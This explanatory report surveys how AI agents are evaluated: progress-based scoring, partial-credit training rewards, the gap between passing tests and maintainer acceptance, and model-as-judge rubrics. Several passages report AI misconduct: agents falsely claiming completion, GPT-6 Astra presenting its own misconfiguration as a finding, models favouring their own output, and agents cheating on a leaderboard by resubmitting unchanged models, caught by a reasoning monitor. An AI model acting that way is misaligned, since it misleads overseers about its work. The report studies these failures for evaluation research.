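A single score at the end of a run doesn't show when the agent made progress. An agent with a final score of 0.4 may have been improving steadily, may have been stuck for two hours, or may have spoiled better work from earlier in the run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by running the scoring program every 30 minutes. It tests 15 models on 77 command-line tasks, with a three-hour limit per task.

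In 30 of the tasks, the agent must rebuild a scientific or engineering program from examples of what it does. The agent sees six examples, and the evaluator holds back three more to test whether the new program works on other inputs. The average score on these tasks was 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with credit for six stages of progress. The higher score depends partly on how much credit the early stages carry, so it doesn't show that the agents had done about two-thirds of the work.

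The scores recorded during a run are more informative. Across 693 runs, the average score rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. After the first half-hour, 267 runs gained more than 0.05, and 60 of them reached 0.95, the level Li and colleagues count as solved. Sixty-five runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. These were concentrated in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position.

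The time limit affects which agent looks best. Agents found 42% of their solutions after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, partly because each of its steps takes a long time.

The agents' own reports and activity could not replace these measurements. The harness tests every claim of completion and sends the agent back to work if the claim is false, so one run can contain many claims. Runs that never passed produced 92% of all claims. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, first claimed to be finished after a median of seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per unsolved run. Among 800 runs that used the full three hours and failed, activity statistics such as the share of editing commands did not reliably show which had made more progress.

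When evaluators check an agent's work midway, the scoring program may leave behind files that reveal the hidden answers. To prevent this, Li and colleagues kept the program separate from the agent and cleared the program's logs before letting the agent continue.

### Rewarding progress in training

Developers can use the same measurements to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. If the only scores are pass and fail, then in a common form of this training the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all failed. If one attempt succeeds, training discourages every step of the failed attempts, including the useful steps.

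Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, rerun a task's checks after every turn, meaning one action by the agent and the tool's response. If Φ_t is the fraction of checks that pass after turn *t*, the reward for that turn is

r_t = c(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}),

where *c* is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. Only checks that fail at the start count, so Φ_0 is zero.

Suppose a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the alarms called Gym and Work switched off. There are three checks, so each is worth 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.167. An agent that reads the list of alarms and stops earns nothing. One that moves the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym but forgets Work earns 0.333. Both agents fail the task, but they now receive different rewards in training. A turn that undoes earlier progress gets a negative reward, so an agent gains nothing by switching an alarm off and on again.

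The agent needs the information in the list, but reading it earns no reward itself. Ma and colleagues therefore credit each turn with all the rewards from that turn onwards. Reading the list just before a useful change then gets as much credit as the change, and turns after the change get less.

The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. With partial credit, the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that used only final outcomes. The lead shrank to about one point for the middle size and almost nothing for the largest. One likely reason is that larger models fail less often, so partial credit has less to add. The timing of the credit also mattered. When the researchers added only the final fraction of passed checks to each attempt's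 score, the smallest model completed 65.4%, slightly less than the 66.3% it reached with the same method without partial credit.

The method needs checks that a program can rerun on unfinished work. It gives every check the same weight, and it adds little when a task has only one or two checks.

Web research has few such checks, because reading a page doesn't change a file or a database. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead measure how much easier the known answer becomes to predict. After each tool call, a fixed copy of the original model reads the transcript so far and calculates the probability of the correct answer. Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after *k* calls. The remaining distance to the answer is d_k = −ℓ_k + ε, where ε is a small positive constant, and the credit for the next call is

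δ_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1}).

The ratio makes the credit depend on the fraction of the remaining distance that a call removes. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 earns about 0.69, while going from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. With the basic formula, the credits over a whole run add up to exactly log(d_0 / d_T), where *T* is the number of calls, so pointless searches can't increase the total. This is no longer exact in training, where Tao and colleagues average the credit over a call and the two after it, because a search may help only once the agent opens one of the results. They also keep the reward for a correct final answer.

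On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research in a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 7.2% to 35.6%. Training on outcomes alone raised it to 30.0%, so the extra credit accounts for less than six of the 28 points gained. A 30-billion-parameter model rose from 8.4% to 42.6%, compared with 39.7% for the best method without this credit.

The results depend on the settings, although the evidence comes from single training runs. Giving the extra credit too much weight reduced the smaller model's score to 31.1%, and averaging over too many calls reduced it to 28.9%, below the score from training on outcomes alone. The method also requires a short, known answer. A note to customers can be written well in many ways, so the probability of one particular text would be a poor measure of progress. Even for a short answer, the probability could rise because a page contains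 the answer, even if the agent doesn't notice it.

### When nine checkpoints out of ten are not 90% of the work

Suppose two agents, A and B, attempt the invoicing task (the numbers here are invented). A meets nine of the ten checkpoints, missing the one about refunds, and B meets two. Both fail the task, but if the checkpoints are weighted equally, A scores 90% and B scores 20%, so A appears almost finished.

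A programmer then finds that the program doesn't record which invoice a refund belongs to. To apply the right rate, the agent must link every refund, including the old ones, to its invoice. She estimates eight hours for this and two hours for the other nine checkpoints together, so A has done only 20% of the work measured in hours.

Run B may even be closer to finishing. Its two checkpoints represent half an hour of work, but it has also done six of the eight hours of work needed for refunds. The score gives no credit for those six hours because the refunds don't work yet.

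| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints met | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Score with equal weights | 90% | 20% |
| Score weighted by hours | 20% | 5% |
| Score weighted by hours, with refunds split into four equal parts | 20% | 65% |
| Hours of work left | 8 | 3.5 |

Weighting by hours corrects A's score, but B's score improves only when the evaluator also splits the refund checkpoint. However, the smaller checkpoints may describe only one way of solving the problem, so an agent that finds another would lose credit. Human hours are also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents averaged less than 30% on 44.4% of the tasks that would take a person under half an hour.

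A score of 90% therefore means that a run met checkpoints carrying 90% of the weight, not that 90% of the effort is done. If the evaluator also reports the unmet checkpoints, the firm can better estimate what remains.

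## What passing the tests leaves out

A run can meet every checkpoint and still produce work that its user would send back. The agent in the invoicing example might write the new tax rate into eleven separate places in the program. The tests would pass and the sample invoices would come out right, but the next time the rate changed, a programmer would have to find all eleven. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that hidden tests can't detect this kind of damage because they check only local behaviour. A reviewer who knows the project might reject the same code immediately.

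More tests would probably catch only a small part of what the current tests miss. Gorinova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 7.8% of the SWE-bench solutions counted as solved failed other tests written by the projects' developers. It seems those developers would reject a much larger share.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, was the first attempt to measure that share, and it was small. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be added to the projects without changes.

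All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR guessed that a passing submission would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job. The agent had therefore done useful work, though less than a pass suggests.

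Four passing submissions are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In March 2026 METR published a larger study that addressed both problems. METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and SWE-bench Verified includes issues from all three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 by human developers, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The AI patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

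The maintainers didn't know which patches humans had written. They reviewed the patches in GitHub, where such reviews normally take place, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason. Unlike in ordinary reviews, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, because the old versions of the projects couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and asked them to overlook missing tests. Overlooking missing tests favoured the agents, since this was the only fault that all four passing submissions in the pilot shared.

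In its main analysis, METR counted the maintainers' decisions only for patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. It assumed the maintainers would reject all the others.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although each of these had once been good enough to enter the project. A raw acceptance rate would therefore blame the agents for strictness, or plain inconsistency, that human developers face too. METR corrects for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is

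0.34 / 0.68 = 50%.

The test scores need no such correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR's counts of passing patches give rough estimates of the underlying rates. The five models passed the tests on about 57% of the issues, and the maintainers accepted their work on about 22%, or 32% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI patches that had passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

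Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of the bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, of the patches were good. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. A standard 95% interval would run from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. At the two ends of that range, the gap would be very roughly 17 and 30 points, so it would not disappear. The gap would also shrink if some maintainers accepted the human patches more readily because they recognised them as code already in their project.

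False fails, where the tests reject a valid fix, could also narrow the gap. METR had maintainers read patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one. OpenAI's audit suggests that false fails are more common, but neither check used a random sample, so neither gives the rate for the whole benchmark.

To check whether maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Some rejected patches had serious faults, such as breaking other code or failing to solve the reported problem, while others were only badly written. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures came from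 poor code in patches that passed the tests. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models.

The choice of standard matters even more for some summary figures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes when success is judged by tests and 8 minutes when it is judged by maintainers. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary too little in length for precise estimates, so only the large difference between the two figures is reliable.

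### Whether the gap is growing

Over the period studied, adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If that continued, benchmarks would become steadily more misleading, but the evidence for the trend is weak. It is based on only five models, and with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

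The trend also differs across the three projects, with the gap widening over time in Sphinx and pytest but not in scikit-learn. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger, since it appears in all three, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults. The study used one harness and part of one benchmark. The newest model it tested is well behind those of late 2026, so the 24 points shouldn't be used to correct a current score. METR pointed out in the pilot that large open-source projects have strict standards. A small firm may not care about most of them.

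Data from working projects suggest the same thing. Gorinova and colleagues cite a collection of 456,000 pull requests by agents. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, while headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. This comparison is looser because the pull requests involve different tasks from the benchmark's, and a project can reject one for reasons unrelated to its quality.

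### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested much newer models on work its staff do regularly. First, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, informally tried handing over his own tasks. Epoch AI counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough for him to want to use it, and none of his tasks met that standard. When he asked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, to move an article from Google Docs to the group's publishing sites, it transferred some of the text but had trouble with the footnotes.

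In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported a larger version in *We tried to automate Epoch*. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. People graded the results against rubrics that set out what Epoch expects of its staff.

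The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work because, as with the invoicing checkpoints, they may have met the easier items. If an employee had submitted any of the results, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models, for example, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its code could still have run without an error and passed a test. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded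 to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) found a similar strength with a different method. An automated system graded 40 complete data science projects against rubrics, and most recent models did well on the structured tasks.

Epoch's average covers only work that models can't yet do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping a task once a model masters it keeps the test useful but also holds the score down. A model could take over a growing share of Epoch's work while its average on the remaining tasks barely moved.

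The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

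Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, an instance of self-preference bias. This makes the review harder to automate, because a model that rates its own chart above a designer's better one won't reliably send its own back for revision.

A human baseline would help in interpreting these scores. Epoch's rubrics describe what it wants from employees, but an employee's ordinary work might not meet every item either, since METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the patches that human developers had merged. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, had 12 junior accountants do simplified versions of tasks from an accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Without the baseline, a model that scored 50% would look like a poor accountant, even though it would have beaten the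 study's human average. Barton's employer, Mercor, recruits experts to train and test AI models, and the result applies to clearly defined tasks of medium length, which are also the kind that went best at Epoch.

### When gains on a benchmark carry over

Raising a benchmark score doesn't always widen the gap between the score and the quality it is meant to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to raise benchmark scores by training unwanted behaviour out of small open models. The gains largely held up outside those benchmarks. The agents worked separately on ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

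Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submitted it for scoring. It could then see all five agents' results before trying again.

Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For a benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

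closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by working on the easy benchmarks and neglecting another.

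For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations meant to bring out bad behaviour. The trained models did better on almost every behaviour and length of conversation, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The Petri results are cleaner evidence because the researchers didn't use them to choose methods, whereas they used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further.

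The variety of the benchmarks seems to have been essential. The jailbreak set, for instance, disguised harmful requests in three ways, so a method that defended against only one would score badly. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

The researchers also closed off the obvious shortcuts. Agents submitted a trained model without seeing the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden data. Because a model can become safer by refusing everything, the researchers disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Before each training run, another model read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

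Some agents tried to cheat anyway. A later review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a method that the paper reports. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

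The agents also did better than 28 safety researchers who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%. But the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The difference may reflect repeated feedback as much as the quality of the ideas.

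Gains on the visible benchmarks did not carry over perfectly to the Petri audits. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a model judged to be novel. These matched or beat the ordinary methods on the visible benchmarks, but in the Petri audits one did much better on power seeking and the other did worse on sycophancy. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

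The method also depends on knowing what to measure. An agent can't reduce a behaviour that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and training may have harmed abilities that the researchers didn't test. Petri audits only approximate how a model behaves in use.

A SWE-bench score doesn't measure how easy code will be to maintain, so optimising the score doesn't push an agent to fix what maintainers complained about in code that passed its tests but failed review. Gorinova and colleagues suggest checking properties that any good solution should have, such as reusing existing code and following the project's conventions. They think the central open problem in evaluating coding agents is how to define such properties without dictating how the agent should work.

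### Using tests as a floor

For an evaluator without such a set of measures, the practical rule is to use tests as a floor. Failing them is normally enough to reject a piece of work, while passing them makes it a candidate for acceptance. To find out how many candidates are acceptable, people need to review a random sample of them. If *s* is the share of runs that pass the tests, *a* the share of passing work that reviewers accept and *b* the share of failing work they would accept, the overall share of acceptable work is

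*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

METR's main analysis sets *b* to zero. Reading a few failed runs as well shows whether that is reasonable.

Suppose the firm in the invoicing example has an agent attempt 500 small changes to its software over a year, and 400 pass the tests (the numbers are invented). Two programmers review 30 of the 400 and accept 21, or 70%. If the 100 changes that failed the tests are all unacceptable, the agent succeeds on an estimated 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the changes, though its test score is 80%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 42% to 67%, but even the top is well below 80%.

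The firm should mix some of its programmers' own changes into the sample without marking them. If the reviewers accept 90% of those, METR's adjustment raises the agent's figure to 0.56 / 0.9, or about 62%. The firm could also ask how long each rejected change would take to fix, since a missing comment and a wrong design both count as one rejection.

The reviewers should be people who didn't work with the agent on the task. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent that favoured a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. The analysts were making decisions during the work rather than reviewing it afterwards, but someone whose choices the agent has influenced is poorly placed to judge the result independently.

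An estimate made for one model or project may not hold for another. The gap in METR's study was more than twice as large in pytest as in scikit-learn, and GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the other models. The firm should draw a new sample when it changes the model or the kind of work the agent does. Some of the faults reviewers find can become new checks. If they keep finding the tax rate in eleven places, a script can search for copies of it, leaving reviewers more time for faults that no script would find.

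## Setting up a model as judge

Two programmers can review 30 of an agent's changes to find what the tests miss, but few firms can have people read everything an agent produces. A model judge can read all of it, often for cents or dollars per output. How useful its verdicts are depends partly on what the judge sees, what question it answers and how the evaluator turns the answers into a score.

### From a prompt to a verdict

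The judge's prompt contains the agent's task, the agent's output and instructions for judging it. The judge may write out some reasoning first. It then gives its verdict in a fixed form, such as a number or "met: true", so that a program can read it. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

ŷ = J(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the output, *C* is everything else in the prompt and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from these, the judge has only what it learned in training. If nobody tells it that the tax rate changes on 1 July, it can't know that a customer note giving 1 August is wrong.

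A judge's token probabilities can give the evaluator more information than its printed answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers let the evaluator read these probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the evaluator can record 0.8 instead of "yes". On a scale from 1 to 5, the score can be the average Σ *k* × *p*(*k*), where *p*(*k*) is the probability of the number *k*. With probabilities of 0.5 for 3, 0.4 for 4 and 0.1 for 5, the score is 3.6, although the judge would most likely print 3.

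Using the probability a judge assigns to its answer as the score helps to separate outputs that would otherwise tie. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) warns that direct scores can cluster on one number, such as 3 out of 5, and come out as whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. But a probability of 0.8 doesn't mean that the judge is right 80% of the time. If the judge reasons first, it may also settle on an answer during its reasoning, leaving probabilities close to 0 or 1.

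Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information for a verdict. Qin and colleagues' checklists have a similar option, "abstain", and leave those criteria out of the score. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can also leave them out, give them zero or partial credit, or assume the worst case. A judge setup also needs a rule for verdicts that can't be read. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, retries up to ten times and then records the verdict as missing rather than as "not met".

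### What to ask the judge

A score on a scale is the simplest format because the judge can rate each output in one call. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, so an answer that scores 7 could be accurate but confusing, or clear but wrong. Small differences between scores are also unreliable. On four graded criteria for chatbot answers, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge was usually within one step of the reference label but matched it exactly only 38% to 58% of the time.

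A judge that chooses between two outputs doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. This format suits work with no natural pass mark, such as two customer notes that both contain the required facts. But the choice doesn't show whether either note is good enough to send. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents make 45 pairs for every task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also found that self-preference bias was strongest in this format.

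A rubric shows which faults an output has, and its criteria can differ by task. The judge can mark all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls make it harder for one strong impression, such as elegant prose, to influence the verdict on accuracy. Anthropic recommends them for this reason, as do Rao and Callison-Burch, though Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with separate calls than with a single call.

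Grading each criterion in a separate call also costs more. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three judges each graded answers from 20 models to 610 conversations. With about ten criteria per conversation, one call per criterion comes to about 366,000 calls.

The evaluator can add a reference answer to any of these formats. A reference helps most with factual questions that the judge might get wrong by itself. For open-ended work, it can lead the judge to mark down good answers that differ from it. The firm with the invoicing program would do better to give its judge the correct dates and rates than a sample note.

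### Running both orders and rating the winners

Many judges favour an output because of its position in the prompt. Pombal and colleagues therefore run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the two outputs. An output wins if it wins both runs, or if it wins one and ties the other. If each output wins once, or both runs are ties, the result is a tie.

If the judge compares each pair of outputs twice, with the order swapped, and a disagreement counts as a tie, a judge that always picks the first output will produce only ties. The comparison would be useless, but it wouldn't produce a false winner. Evaluators should report how often the two runs disagree, because a table of ties can mean either that the agents are equally good or that the judge can't tell them apart.

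To turn wins into ratings, evaluators commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the scale familiar from chess, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. For just two agents, the evaluator can work backwards from A's share of the wins, *w*, counting a tie as half a win:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(*w* / (1 − *w*)).

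Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, B wins 20 and 20 are ties. Then *w* is 0.7 and A leads by 147 points. If B scores 64% against a third agent, C, B leads C by 100 points. The model then predicts that A would score about 81% against C, even if nobody has compared them. Real results are rarely this consistent, so with several agents a program finds the ratings that make all the observed results most likely.

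Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the best of three bad agents still gets the highest rating. The rating model also represents each agent's strength with a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

### Making a vague criterion markable

The invoicing task requires a note that a customer with no interest in tax would understand and know how to act on. Two judges could imagine different customers and disagree. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. In its sample rubric for a refund conversation, "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration" leaves much to the judge's interpretation, but the judge can check another criterion by comparing the agent's reply with the refund policy that the agent looked up.

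The firm could replace its requirement with four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The first two sentences say that the tax rate rises from 20% to 21% on 1 July | 3 |
| The note says that invoices dated before 1 July, and refunds against them, keep the old rate | 3 |
| The note says whether the customer needs to do anything and, if so, what | 2 |
| The note explains every tax or accounting term in everyday words, or avoids it | 2 |

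For the first three criteria, the judge can point to a sentence in the note or say that it's missing. The fourth needs examples, since "credit note" may puzzle a customer but "invoice" probably won't. The second has two parts, so the firm must say whether a note that covers invoices but not refunds meets it. If that note deserves partial credit, the firm should split the criterion in two.

A note could meet all four criteria and still be rude or tedious. The firm could add criteria for these faults when it finds them, or have a judge compare notes that meet all four.

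### Adding up a rubric with penalties

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used example of rubric scoring. It has 5,000 health conversations and criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A judge receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

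score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a penalty can matter. A user asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer mentions fluids but neither emergency help nor a dose, so it scores (7 − 10) / 25, or −12%. An opening sentence telling the user to call for help would have raised the score to 17/25, or 68%, because the rubric both rewards that advice and penalises its absence.

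Benchmarks differ in how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues set each negative score to zero. Flathers and colleagues used the original HealthBench scoring program, which limits only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1, and reproduced a published score to within 0.003. If two answers score 80% and −40%, the average is 40% by the first method and 20% by the second. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores even for the average, on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one.

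Negative criteria can confuse a judge, which could easily take "met" to mean "good". For example, a concise answer does *not* meet the criterion "Is overly verbose", so it should lose no points. The grading instructions in *RubricHub* (2026) explain this with examples. HealthBench's original prompt shows the judge each criterion's points, including the minus sign, whereas Pombal and colleagues hide them. Showing the sign may prevent the confusion, but it also reveals which verdict would help the answer.

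*ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that adding up points assumes that each criterion contributes independently. That assumption often fails. Suppose the customer note meets the first, third and fourth criteria but says that refunds for June invoices will carry 21%. It scores 7 out of 10, although some customers will expect the wrong refund. A six-point penalty for any false statement about rates or dates would reduce the score to 1 out of 10. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests summaries of clinical evidence, also deducts six points for a fabricated citation, and it awards five for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right.

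Evaluators should use the same judge throughout a comparison. The three judges in Flathers and colleagues' study ranked the 20 models in almost the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. If evaluators change the judge between two tests, a higher score could therefore be mistaken for progress.

### PaperBench's rubric trees

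A flat list of criteria becomes hard to weight when a task has hundreds of parts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch, arranges each paper's rubric as a tree instead. The root is the whole reproduction, and the branches are the paper's main contributions. These divide into smaller requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves, an average of 416 per paper. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

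The judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. The score of every larger requirement is the weighted average of the parts directly below it:

score = Σ *w_i* × *s_i* / Σ *w_i*,

where *s_i* is the score of part *i* and *w_i* its weight. Repeating this up to the root gives the final score. The weights represent importance to the paper, not how hard the part is to build.

In a tree for the invoicing task, the program might have a weight of 3 and the note a weight of 1. If the note had four equally weighted criteria, each would count for 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%, of the total. Splitting one of them into smaller criteria wouldn't change the note's share, although it would in a flat list unless the evaluator also divided the original criterion's points among the new ones.

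PaperBench has three kinds of leaf, which test whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether its results match the paper. Before grading, a program copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs it, so the judge can distinguish new results from numbers the agent typed in. The judge gets different files for each kind of leaf. When it checks results, for example, it gets the output files and the log but not the source code. Because a submission is often too long to read at once, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

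With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, grading one submission cost about $66, or 16 cents per leaf. Human experts needed tens of hours. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code, without running it, for about $10. Reading the code is a poor substitute for running it, since o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

PaperBench's judge reads the results of a run but can't start another. Other judges can open files, run the program, query a database or click through a web page before giving a verdict. You et al. call this "Agent-as-a-Judge". Such a judge chooses an action, sees the result, adds it to its evidence and either continues or gives a verdict. Some follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the result of the last. Having several models vote on the same text doesn't qualify, because it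 adds no new check.

In the invoicing example, the judge could create an invoice dated 20 June, refund it in July and look at the printed copy. Anthropic reports that Bolt, which makes a tool for building apps, uses agents with a browser to test the apps its agent builds.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tool access helps a judge by giving the same model the same transcripts with and without tools. They collected 516 transcripts of agents searching the web, changing files and databases, or using office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each agent's actions so the judge could inspect the final state. They scored the judge by F1, which combines the share of runs the judge passed that had succeeded with the share of successful runs that it passed.

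With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. If half the runs were successful, a judge that passed every run would score 66.7, which is higher than either model scored without tools. GPT-5 mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1), so Shi and colleagues' conclusion that judges with tools beat the best models without them holds only for DeepSeek-V3.2.

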